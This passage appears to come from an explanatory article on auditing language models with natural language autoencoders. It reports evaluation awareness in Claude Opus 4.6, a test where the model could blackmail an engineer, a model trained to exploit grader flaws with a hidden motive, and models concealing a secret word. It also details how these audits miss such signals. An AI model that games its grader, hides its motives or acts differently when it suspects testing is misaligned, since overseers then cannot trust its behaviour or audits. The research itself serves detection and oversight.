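The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the vector from a text, the text must contain much of the information in the vector. The evaluated autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained 20 to 40% is a reason not to treat the text's omission of something as evidence that it is absent from the activations.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. The explanations also contained signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not expressed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs at rates of 16% on a test of destructive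 actions and 26% on a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved as expected when they changed the conditions. It was generally higher on tests than in real use, rose when they pushed the activations towards evaluation awareness, and fell when they pushed them away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but not the exact percentages. The researchers took about 5% as the noise level after the method flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

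They also tested the explanations. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the two models were probably not using a hidden code. But many specific claims about the input were false. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes or recurred at several positions. In an independent check, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one autoencoder's reconstructor to judge its explanations. The explanations scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but higher than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with chance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* likewise argues that good reconstruction does not make individual claims faithful. The 2026 paper measures reconstruction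 against a floor from mismatched activations.

The method can also miss information that is present. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed evaluation awareness less often than the model's own words did. The researchers had read only 50 random tokens from each response, out of several thousand. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Reading more tokens would not have fully solved this, because even explanations right next to the model's stated suspicions didn't mention them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to conceal a secret word, and the explanations named the word at only 14 to 27% of positions.

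The choice of layer mattered in another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Explanations from just before the middle of the network described these as flaws, but those from two thirds of the way through did not. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, automated auditors discovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the method, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Even at 15% sensitivity, an audit that finds nothing provides almost no assurance.

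Successful results also need a control. The verbaliser in that experiment began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. It could in principle have supplied the answer itself, as the probe in the shopping audit did. Giving the verbaliser activations from a model without the hidden motive would test this.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a low score only with the details of how the auditor obtained it. Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal for "audit cards", which would record the level of access, among other things. For probes, the record should also cover the probe families, the controls and the uncertainty. For the invented speech audit, it might look like this:

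| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Layer 12, all 500 positions, after the removal step |
| Probe families | Linear, one hidden layer of 256 units, small transformer |
| Receptive fields | 1, 25 and 500 positions |
| Data | 40,000 speakers for training and 10,000 others for testing |
| Ceiling | 88%, from a network trained on the audio |
| Floors | 50% with shuffled labels, 56–68% on an untrained copy |
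| Sensitivity | Recovered planted signals with an ideal accuracy of 60%, in three forms |
| Interval | All 90% intervals between 49.4% and 51.7%, with a margin of 47–53% chosen in advance |

The finding could then read: "Linear, nonlinear, local and global probes of layer 12 did not detect the speaker's age group. Their accuracy on 10,000 new speakers was 50.2% to 50.9%, within our margin for a negligible effect. The same probes recovered planted signals for which the best possible accuracy was 60%. The information could still be present as a weaker signal, in another layer, or in a form of encoding that we did not test."
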